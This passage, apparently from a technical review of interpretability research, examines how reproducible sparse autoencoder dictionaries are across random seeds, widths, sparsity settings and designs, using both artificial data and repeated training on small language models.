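
- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the latents for atoms that are common in both.
- Sufficiently wide SAEs should recover both a general concept and its special cases, even if the general one disappears at intermediate widths.

They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents trained on about 90 million embeddings. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder vectors for Google's model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had a match in all five wider SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of decoder vectors matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that depends heavily on the data. Some of the training sets overlapped,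 which probably raised the match rates for both methods.

The third prediction also held on average. The SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at detecting every level of three hierarchies. In Google's model, the latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" at width 512, 24% at width 2,048 and 95% at width 131,072. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use more latents per input, so it may come from a sparsity limit that was too tight. However, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs on language-model layers at every width and sparsity they tried.

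### The test across seeds

As a control, Peng and colleagues retrained three of the SAEs for Google's model with a different seed. They matched decoder vectors one to one, with a cosine of at least 0.7:

| Width | k | Latents matched across seeds | Share of the dictionary | Share with a match in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
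| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

As width grows, the share of matched latents falls, but their number rises 38-fold. This fits a shared core that grows with width, plus a less reproducible remainder of 14,912 latents at the largest width. Latent frequency also fits the theory. In 80% to 92% of pairs drawn from the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a latent that persisted in all wider SAEs is more common than one that did not.

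This is not a demanding test, because the theory doesn't give a value for C, so hardly any share of matched latents could contradict it. Each width had only one extra seed, and k changed along with the width. All three widths had the same number of training steps, so the average latent in the widest SAE fired about 32 times less often during training than in the narrowest. Some of the drop to 54.5% may come from insufficient training. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of language models, where most coverage checks take place.

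The theory also complicates matching by decoder vectors. Suppose a general concept with direction aₚ is active whenever a special case with direction a_c is active. Then, for any λ ≥ 0,

zₚaₚ + z_c a_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ)

Both sides use two latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. If aₚ and a_c are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between a_c and its replacement is 1/√(1 + λ²), which is below 0.7 once λ exceeds 1.02. Two runs could therefore have latents for the special case that fire identically but do not count as a match. Comparing activations instead avoids this problem. When Peng and colleagues did this, 59.7% and 66.4% of latents at width 4,096 persisted in all wider SAEs.

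### Concepts with several dimensions

The atomic theory assumes that each concept has a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that study representations with higher-dimensional structure, where a concept's values may lie along a manifold (a smooth curve or surface). In that case, two perfectly trained SAEs can disagree, because a space of several dimensions has many equally good sets of axes.

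Suppose a model represents hue as a circle in a plane, with all hues equally common. Three latents at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct every hue with at most two of them active. Rotating all three by the same angle leaves accuracy and sparsity unchanged, so the loss is the same at every angle. After a rotation of 60 degrees, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the original dictionary. If two runs settle on random angles, there is about a 24% chance that none of the three latents in one run has a match in the other at the 0.7 threshold.

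Disagreement increases with the number of dimensions. For eleven latents in ten dimensions, the bound on chance similarity limits the average nearest-neighbour cosine to at most 0.69. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the hue code, which needs k = 2, because three latents in one plane have a spark of 3. Two latents with negative activations allowed would satisfy the spark condition, but they would nearly always occur together, so no overlap would isolate either of them.

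The argument depends on the values being spread evenly around the circle. If a model instead represents the seven days of the week as seven points on the circle, an SAE can give each day its own latent and use only one at a time. Training then favors the same seven directions in every run.

In a reply of this kind, Peng and colleagues took twelve month-related latents from their widest SAE for Google's model and showed that these latents' activations alone reproduce the circular arrangement of the 366 dates. Eight colour latents did the same for hues. Circular structure can therefore arise from ordinary latents that fire on overlapping inputs. But they chose the latents by inspection and did not check whether another seed would produce the same ones. Unlike months, which have fixed boundaries, the hue circle has nothing to determine where one latent should take over from the next.

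Under the two accounts, widening the SAE would have different effects. If unmatched latents represent rare atoms or mixtures of atoms, more latents and a suitable k should make them consistent between runs. If they divide up a continuous concept, more latents would divide it more finely but leave the boundaries arbitrary. One run might then have a latent centred on red, while another splits red between latents for orange and pink, and a search for a single "red" latent would count the concept as covered only in the first run. Artificial data can help distinguish the two accounts, because the researcher knows how many dimensions each planted concept has.

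## Experiments on artificial data with known true features

With artificial data, researchers choose the true features, build activations from them and check whether an SAE finds them. They know every feature and its direction, so they can check a coverage figure against the truth. Song and colleagues draw the directions at random. For each data point, they pick k features, give each a random strength and add up the scaled directions. They train the SAE only on these sums.

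They score recovery with the same formula as PW-MCC, except that they pair latents with true features instead of with another run's latents. The number of pairs is the smaller of the two counts, so if there are more features than latents, the leftover features do not lower the score. They trained SAEs from five seeds in each of three settings, with these results for the TopK design:

| True features | Latents | Features active at once | Recovery score | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
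|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | close to the recovery score |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

### As many latents as features

With 16 latents for 16 features, the TopK SAEs came close to the result the uniqueness theorem guarantees under ideal conditions. The average cosine was 0.97, so at most one of the 16 features can lack a partner with a cosine above 0.7.

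The standard design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, reached 0.72 during training and then fell back to 0.63. That is barely above chance, which gives about 0.6 at this size under the best one-to-one pairing. The comparison may also be unfair, because Song and colleagues drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. A ReLU latent cannot be negative, so each such feature needs two latents, and 16 latents can represent only eight features. The TopK encoder in their proofs avoids this problem by keeping the largest values of either sign.

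In both designs, agreement between runs followed recovery throughout training. Song and colleagues therefore propose PW-MCC as a stand-in for recovery when the true features are unknown. The TopK curves support this, but the standard SAE's curves add little evidence because both of its scores ended near chance.

The 0.97 also depends on setting the SAE's k to the true number of active features, which is unknown for a real model. In a separate test with 8 of 40 features active at once, Song and colleagues varied k from 2 to 16. Recovery peaked at k = 8 and fell faster below the peak than above it. If k is too small, an SAE has to merge or ignore features, and if k is too large, it can learn near-duplicates. They advise erring upwards, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because its data again had 8 dimensions, where any nine vectors are linearly dependent,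 so the spark condition fails badly at k = 8. If activations can take either sign, any eight independent latents rebuild every data point exactly, so the data don't determine a dictionary.

### Too little room

With 80 latents for 800 equally common features, at least 720 features have no latent of their own. Coverage is therefore at most 10%, although the recovery score is 0.75.

Chance accounts for much of even the 0.75. When Song and colleagues repeated this setting with 100,000 data points in 20 dimensions, the SAEs scored 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement. In 20 dimensions, a random vector has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 random features, and two random dictionaries of 80 latents would score about 0.5 for agreement. So the trained latents were only slightly closer to true features than random ones would be, and many are probably compromises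 between several features.

The same experiment shows that agreement between runs can rise without better recovery of the true features. Song and colleagues sorted the features into clusters, so that each data point drew all its active features from one cluster. Increasing the number of clusters from one to 100 raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67, while recovery stayed at about 0.74.

Concepts in real text are not equally common, so they next gave the clusters unequal frequencies. There were ten clusters of 80 features, and the cluster at rank i occurred with a probability pᵢ proportional to 1/i. The SAE again had 80 latents. They counted the latents that matched features in each cluster and found that the number followed

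Dᵢ ≈ width × pᵢ^β ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^β

with β ≈ 1.34. Because β is above 1, the SAE favours common clusters even more than the data do. The most common cluster occurs ten times as often as the rarest, but by this formula it gets about 22 times as many latents, roughly 36 against fewer than two. The 80 features of the rarest cluster have to share those one or two. When Song and colleagues made the frequencies steeper, β stayed between 1.26 and 1.46. In the steepest case, the SAE recovered only the very top clusters to any useful degree.

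Song and colleagues' largest experiment used 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters, with a frequency curve that imitates word frequencies by declining gradually up to rank 40,000 and steeply after that. They trained TopK SAEs with 80, 160, 1,000 and 10,000 latents and compared how often a matched pair of latents fired with how similar their vectors were. The link was weak in the two narrowest SAEs, clear at 1,000 latents and strong at 10,000, where frequent latents agreed much better across runs than rare ones. They attribute this to frequent clusters getting enough latents to cover their features while rare clusters get too few.

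The trend itself is probably real, because chance similarity is the same for common and rare latents, but the design allows other explanations:

- The training set had only 100,000 data points. By the frequency formula, clusters beyond about rank 9,600 should appear less than once, so roughly four in five clusters were likely to be absent or nearly absent from the data. No number of latents would help with those.
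- Each data point takes eight features from a cluster of about eight, so the features of a cluster nearly always occur together. With normally distributed strengths, such data reveal the space that the eight features span but not their separate directions.
- With 10,000 latents in 20 dimensions, two random dictionaries would agree at about 0.74, which is above the usual match threshold.

The experiment therefore links rarity to disagreement, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from too few latents and how much from too few examples.

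When a dictionary has too few latents to cover every concept, a concept such as xenon can have a latent in one run and none in the next, so the result of a coverage check can depend on the run. A wider dictionary or more text about xenon would make a xenon latent more likely.

### Surplus latents

With 160 latents for 80 features, the recovery score was 0.95, which implies that at least 67 of the features have a matching latent with a similarity above 0.7. But agreement between runs was only 0.77.

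The two scores differ because they count different latents. Recovery uses only the best latent for each of the 80 features and leaves out the other 80 latents, while agreement pairs all 160 with latents in the other run. Song and colleagues ranked the latents by how close they were to a true feature and found that closeness declined slowly and was still high well past the 80th. Many of the extra latents are therefore near-duplicates. The duplicates are arranged differently in each run, but one-to-one matching still has to pair them, a problem Song and colleagues call selection ambiguity. It lessened during training but did not disappear.

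Surplus latents do less harm to coverage than the agreement score suggests. Suppose a latent in each of two runs has a cosine of 0.95 with the same true feature. Their cosine with each other is then at least

2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805

so nearest-neighbour matching at 0.7 would pair them. Both runs have found the concept, using latents with somewhat different vectors.

Duplicate latents could still cause a feature to be missed if each fired on only some of the inputs that contain it. Each might then fail an F1 test that a single latent would pass. Song and colleagues compared the latents' directions, not when they fire, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

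### Shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dataset with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, designed so that capacity would not be the limiting factor. Eighty features have unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features, all at strength one. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 on this data from several seeds.

The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, and their latents aligned almost exactly with the true features. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 25%, and their latents matched the true features less closely.

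The features in the plane are hard to recover because the SAE receives only their sum. In about half of the data points, two or more of the 20 features are active at once, and many other combinations of directions could produce the same sum. As with the hue circle, the uniqueness theorem does not guarantee a unique solution here.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace these latents span was more similar across seeds than chance would produce, and they conclude that different runs learn different axes within the same plane. However, different axes alone would not give a figure as low as 25%. If four latents are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, and a match at 0.7 allows almost 46 degrees. If each run had placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, nearly all would have had a match. So either many of the unstable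 latents point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in pieces of ordinary features, or each run used very few latents for the plane.

In either case, a search for one of the 20 features would usually fail, even though the activations contain it. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the original 20 directions by clustering the data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired. Such a concept is represented, but not by any single latent, and retraining with a new seed mostly produces a different set of unsatisfactory latents.

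Where a concept's examples lie can also prevent any single latent from learning it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points instead of a direction, and distinguishes three standards for learning it. Detection requires that some latent, or group of latents firing together, covers every example. Separation also requires that the latent or group stays off on all other data. Approximation further requires that it stays off in regions with no data yet, so that it would not fire on new data there.

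A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can provably separate a concept only if such a boundary can divide the concept's examples from all others. No flat boundary can do this for a cluster surrounded by other examples. A group of latents that must all fire at once can enclose a region with several boundaries, so it can isolate such a cluster as long as no other examples lie inside the cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing it.

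The test data were points in a plane, forming either eight separate clusters or twelve overlapping ones. For one surrounded cluster, the best single latent of a TopK SAE had an F1 of 0.46, and a group of three reached 0.96. With a ReLU SAE, F1 rose from 0.41 for one latent to 0.85 for four. Overlapping concepts were harder to capture. For a concept that overlapped with three others, judged by the approximation standard, a ReLU SAE reached 0.28 with one latent and only 0.63 with five. Under a coverage criterion that requires a single latent with F1 above 0.8, all of these concepts would count as missing.

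Zhang and colleagues trained each SAE from ten seeds, but for separation they report the seed with the highest F1. This suits their question of what an SAE can represent, but it overstates what one run is likely to achieve. If a concept had a 20% chance of getting a good latent in any single run, at least one of ten runs would produce one 89% of the time.

### Good reconstruction without the features

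In one experiment, SAEs trained from different seeds all fail in much the same way. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran part of a test that the mathematician Lionel Levine had posed as an open problem, which asks when SAEs recover true features and when they merge or split them. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions. An ordinary feature is present in one data point in 32, so about eight are active at once, with strengths between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features come in parent-child pairs, where the child occurs only when its parent does, and this arrangement produces absorption.

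Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, with 20 seeds in each of ten settings, and counted a dictionary as recovered only if each of the 256 true features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs recovered the full dictionary. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.4%) occurred, and the best setting averaged 3.6%.

The reconstructions were still nearly perfect, with a squared error of around a thousandth of the data's squared length or less. The SAEs achieved this by activating far too many latents. In one setting, an average of 123 of the 256 latents were active on each data point, when only eight true features were. Across the ten settings, the activations were 10 to 28 times as dense as they should have been. The L1 penalty allows this because it penalizes only the total strength of the activations.

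Longer training did not help. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the number of updates moved the median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with standard small-batch training, over a full grid of penalties, widths and degrees of pairing. No run recovered the dictionary, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so. The best setting averaged 4.6% matched features.

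How bad this is for coverage depends on whether features are matched to latents by direction or by firing. That median of 0.727 is well above the roughly 0.34 that random latents would give, and it means that more than half the features have a latent above the usual threshold of 0.7, though fewer than 1% have one above 0.95. But the average latent in that setting fires on 45% of the data points, while an ordinary feature is present in only 3%. Even if such a latent never missed the feature, its F1 could not exceed about 0.13 unless the researcher counted only its strongest activations, so the dictionary would cover almost none of the list by firing.

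Plascencia reports that final losses across seeds agreed to three decimal places, but not whether the dictionaries matched. The missed features therefore do not come from a few unlucky runs, and another seed is unlikely to help. The SAEs also never merged a parent feature with its child, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, easily produced absorption with four features in 50 dimensions. Plascencia's data are much more crowded, and most latents are not close enough to any feature for absorption to show.

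This outcome may not hold for every SAE. Plascencia tested one design, without the techniques that revive dead latents, on a single random draw of the 256 directions. The strongest penalty tried was 0.01, which is small compared with strengths of 1 to 2, although alignment was already falling at that value. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any change of penalty or pairing did. Plascencia lists other SAE designs as a next step, and TopK is an obvious candidate because its design prevents the dense activations.

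### What artificial data cannot show

An artificial experiment can show that a cause is enough to make runs disagree, but not that it operates in a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their plane accounts for one way latents can be unstable, and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises that way. Several causes probably operate together in a real dictionary. Song and colleagues expect a single SAE to have spare latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones, although in their ten-cluster runs even the most common cluster had fewer latents than features. When a latent from a real model has no match in another run, its vector alone is not enough to identify the cause.

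These vector-based experiments also assume, rather than test, that every true feature is a fixed direction and that activations are exact sums of a few features. In a real model, the linear representation hypothesis may hold for only some concepts. Artificial features also have no meaning, so the experiments leave out human decisions about what counts as a concept, such as whether "deception" is one concept or several. An SAE that recovered every direction a model uses could still lack a latent for a concept someone wants to find.

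The percentages are also unlikely to carry over to a language model, because the experiments use only 2 to 64 dimensions, where chance similarity is much higher. The link between frequency and agreement is a better candidate, because researchers can test it by training autoencoders repeatedly on a real model, without knowing the true features.

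## Repeated training on real models: how much two runs share

To measure how much a dictionary depends on its seed, researchers train it again on the same model and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one small model, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 on another, and Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs two or three times each. Their best-known figures for the agreement between two runs are 30%, 42%, 75% and 0.80. These figures differ partly because the studies count different things and partly because the SAEs differ in width, number of active latents, length of training and design.

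### Nine runs on Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. An MLP, or feedforward network, is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Most of the other studies instead use the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They trained each SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text dataset also used to train Pythia.

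Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder vectors to agree, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. An apparently earlier blog post from their research group, EleutherAI, reports 53% for what looks like the same setup, so I would not read much into a ten-point difference between two studies.

They then trained seven more SAEs and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so latents must differ widely in how likely they are to reappear. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the 65% of latents with at least one match had matches in about five of the eight other runs on average.

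The unmatched share fell slowly as the comparison included more runs. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that some latents will never find a counterpart. Nine runs cannot establish "never", because a latent with a 5% chance of reappearing in each run would be absent from all eight other runs about two times in three. The difference between rarely and never hardly matters for a coverage check, since a latent that forms in one run out of twenty will be missing from almost any dictionary.

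Overlap was lowest, at 30%, for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested. They attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss having many local minima. They add that the TopK rule may increase the disagreement, because a tiny change in the input can switch a latent on or off.

### 96 runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, using 1 billion tokens of web text for each SAE. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs share, on average, roughly three quarters of their latents by the decoder-only rule.

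About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% fall between the 5% and 95% limits, and they must reappear about 60% of the time on average for the overall average to be 0.75. So for more than a third of the latents, one more run could easily either reproduce the latent or miss it.

A second table in the same paper lists 45% of latents as stable and 8% as unstable for GPT-2 at the same layer and width. There is no obvious reason for the difference, so gaps of a few points between settings are probably not meaningful.

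They also compared SAE designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
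| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. In this table, greater stability comes with lower explained variance. With about 60 active latents, the L1 design has almost no unstable latents but explains 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK.

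The tradeoff for greater stability depends on whether we match the designs on sparsity or on explained variance. At similar explained variance (0.856 for L1 and 0.862 for TopK), the L1 SAE still has more stable latents than the TopK SAE (76% against 62%), but it needs nearly three times as many active latents (91 against 32). JumpReLU loses less sparsity. At an explained variance of 0.902, 60% of its latents are stable, compared with 50% for TopK, and it uses only 13 more active latents per token.

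### The average cosine of 0.80

Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, using the residual stream of two models. They trained three seeds with 16,384 latents at layer 8 of Pythia 160M, and two seeds with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They scored the SAEs with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity after pairing latents one-to-one between runs.

| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
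|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, so the sparsity penalty does not weaken active latents. P-Anneal starts training with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it to one that better approximates the number of active latents.

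For every design, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The 0.82 therefore comes from a TopK SAE tuned for agreement. Someone who chose k for good reconstruction would probably get a lower score, because agreement on Pythia was highest at k = 20, the smallest of the six settings.

They also sorted the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia by cosine similarity. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most about 83% can pass the usual threshold of 0.7. If this pair of SAEs had the typical average of 0.82, at least 54% must pass, or the average would be lower. A tuned TopK SAE on Pythia would then share between 54% and 83% of its decoder vectors with another run, which is consistent with the 75% for GPT-2.

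### Why the headline figures differ

The main results for TopK SAEs are:

| Source | Model | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | 131,000 | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | as above | 42% |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
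| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in one other run | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | average decoder cosine | 0.82 |

The 64% and 75% figures differ less than they appear to, because the 64% counts only latents that match in both of two other runs. The share that matches in a single other run is therefore at least 64%.

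EleutherAI's results at 131,000 latents show how much the strict rule behind the two lowest figures can matter. Under a more lenient rule, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, whatever the cosine, more than 30% of latents still failed. The lenient rule could therefore accept up to 70% of latents, but it still leaves considerable disagreement between wide dictionaries.

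The studies also used different SAEs. The two lowest figures come from the two widest dictionaries in the table, both trained on feedforward outputs. The table alone cannot separate these causes, but the experiments that change one setting at a time partly do.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as they added latents to their Pythia SAEs with everything else equal, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. Peng and colleagues found a similar drop on an embedding model, where the share of matched latents fell from 92% at width 512 to 55% at width 32,768.

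Narrow dictionaries therefore share the most latents between runs. Paulo and Belrose note that two earlier studies found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2, and that those SAEs had fewer latents than their own and used ReLU instead of TopK. A narrow dictionary can share most of its latents with one from another run and still be a poor tool for checking concept coverage, because both may lack the rarer concepts.

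The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are less uniform. They trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers of three models, and the cells below give the percentages of stable and unstable latents:

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34 / 22 | 36 / 16 | 39 / 9 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45 / 8 | 44 / 7 | 43 / 5 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48 / 3 | 47 / 4 | 43 / 4 |
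| Pythia 160M | 4 | 42 / 14 | 56 / 11 | 63 / 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 51 / 6 | 57 / 10 | 32 / 47 |
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 46 / 6 | 53 / 8 | 46 / 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65 / 4 | 65 / 3 | 59 / 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56 / 1 | 55 / 1 | 48 / 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68 / <1 | 63 / <1 | 51 / 2 |

Quadrupling the width lowered the stable share in seven of the nine rows, by less than one to about 20 percentage points, and raised it in the other two, layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of Pythia. The unstable share fell in four rows and rose in five. Its jump to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia looks more like a failure of that configuration than a general effect of width.

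The number of stable latents can rise even when their share falls. In every row, the widest dictionary has four times as many latents as the narrowest and at least 2.4 times as many stable ones. The number of stable latents is more useful than their share for judging coverage, and it suggests that widening a dictionary adds both stable and unstable latents.

Insufficient training may explain some of the falling share, as it may for Peng and colleagues' SAEs. With k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens, the average latent fires about 3.9 million times at width 16,384 but just under 1 million times at width 65,536.

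### The number of active latents

In TopK SAEs, a larger k improves reconstruction but reduces agreement between runs. In the GPT-2 comparison, going from 32 to 80 active latents raised explained variance from 0.86 to 0.90, cut the stable share from 62% to 50% and more than doubled the unstable share. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia 160M.

The share of stable latents can fall sharply as k increases. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional layer 3 of Pythia 70M. After 1 billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 79% of latents fired fewer than 100 times on a test set of 1.3 million tokens. These rarely active latents only partly explain the drop, since just 16% of the remaining latents were stable.

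At k = 256, the number of active latents is half the activation dimension. With so many latents active, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the data well, so the sparsity constraint does little to favour one of them. In 512 dimensions, 256 is also the largest k at which randomly chosen directions satisfy the spark condition.

Lowering k does not always improve agreement. On Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, Song and colleagues got their best TopK score at k = 80, not at 20 or 40. Recovery in their artificial data was also worse when k was below the true number of active features. The best k for agreement probably depends on the model and the layer, and finding it requires repeating the training at several values.

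JumpReLU does not show the trend in the GPT-2 comparison, where its stable share stayed at 60% to 62% as the number of active latents rose from 29 to 93. Gerasimov and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK almost identical, and suggest that fixing the number of active latents, whether per token or across a batch, is the main source of seed dependence.

### Training length

In all of these studies, longer training made runs more alike but never eliminated the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 setup on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents dropped early, to about 10% at 1 billion tokens, then flattened out at about 8%, so the last tenfold increase in training removed only about a fifth of the unstable latents. The stable share rose over the whole range, but by less and less.

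The Pythia 70M runs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* cover the steep part of this curve. At k = 64, 15% of latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, excluding latents that matched in only one of the two other runs. The curves for k = 64 and k = 128 are S-shaped, with little agreement at first and then a rapid rise. At k = 256, agreement stayed near zero, so extra training did not make up for a badly chosen k.

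To test how much data an SAE needs, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. Reconstructions from the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as those from the SAEs trained on 500 million, and the SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million came very close to the 500-million result.

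The latents took much longer to settle. After 5 million training tokens, only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B had a strict match in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million, 29% did. These percentages measure how close a short run comes to a long one, so they are not directly comparable with the agreement between two runs of equal length. They fit Liu's finding that dictionaries keep converging long after reconstruction error stops improving.

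If training stopped when the loss levelled off, a concept missing from the dictionary might therefore have gained a latent with more training. But the plateau at 8% suggests that longer training alone will not make a TopK dictionary independent of its seed.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that feature absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement between runs. Absorption could make dictionaries differ if each run absorbed a general concept into different specific latents. But absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active (smaller k) and when training goes on longer, whereas disagreement decreases in both cases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although they caution that the test for it was designed with the residual stream in mind.

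### Layer, site and model

How much two runs share depends on the layer, and the pattern differs between models. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents became more stable with depth. At 16,384 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in Gemma 2 2B, from 4% to under 1%, but some Pythia settings did not follow this pattern. For Pythia's MLP outputs, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

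Training on MLP outputs rather than the residual stream has no consistent effect on overlap either. In Paulo and Belrose, the MLP latents overlapped more than the residual stream ones on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, another small language model, but not on Pythia. The paper's low overlap figures therefore probably don't come from using MLPs.

The 30% for Llama is more likely due to the width of the SAEs than to the size of the model. Paulo and Belrose scaled the width with the size of the activation vector, so their largest model also had their widest SAEs. Gemma 2 2B is much larger than GPT-2, yet at equal widths it has more stable latents at every layer Gerasimov and colleagues tested. However, Llama 3 8B is larger than both and was not tested in this way at a smaller width.

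### Whether L1 or TopK dictionaries agree more

Studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more consistent, with 81% of latents stable against 52% for TopK. Song and colleagues found that ordinary L1 SAEs were the least consistent on both models they tested and TopK SAEs were the most consistent.

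The L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 agreed with each other more than those on Pythia did, and the difference in measures cannot explain this. Matched pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7, so with an average cosine of 0.47, at most 68% of the L1 latents on Pythia can have matched. On GPT-2, 81% of the L1 latents reappeared at least 95% of the time, so two runs share at least 77% of their latents on average.

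Dead latents are the most likely reason. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many more dead or nearly dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the average. A dead latent stops learning, so its direction depends largely on where it started. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, and only 0.3% of the latents in their L1 dictionary were unstable, so very few could have been dead and pointing in random directions.

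The tuning may also have favoured TopK. On Pythia, the L1 design scored best at the strongest penalty in the sweep, so a stronger one might have done better. TopK scored best at k = 20, where results from the other studies also suggest it would agree well. The GPT-2 comparison started at k = 32.

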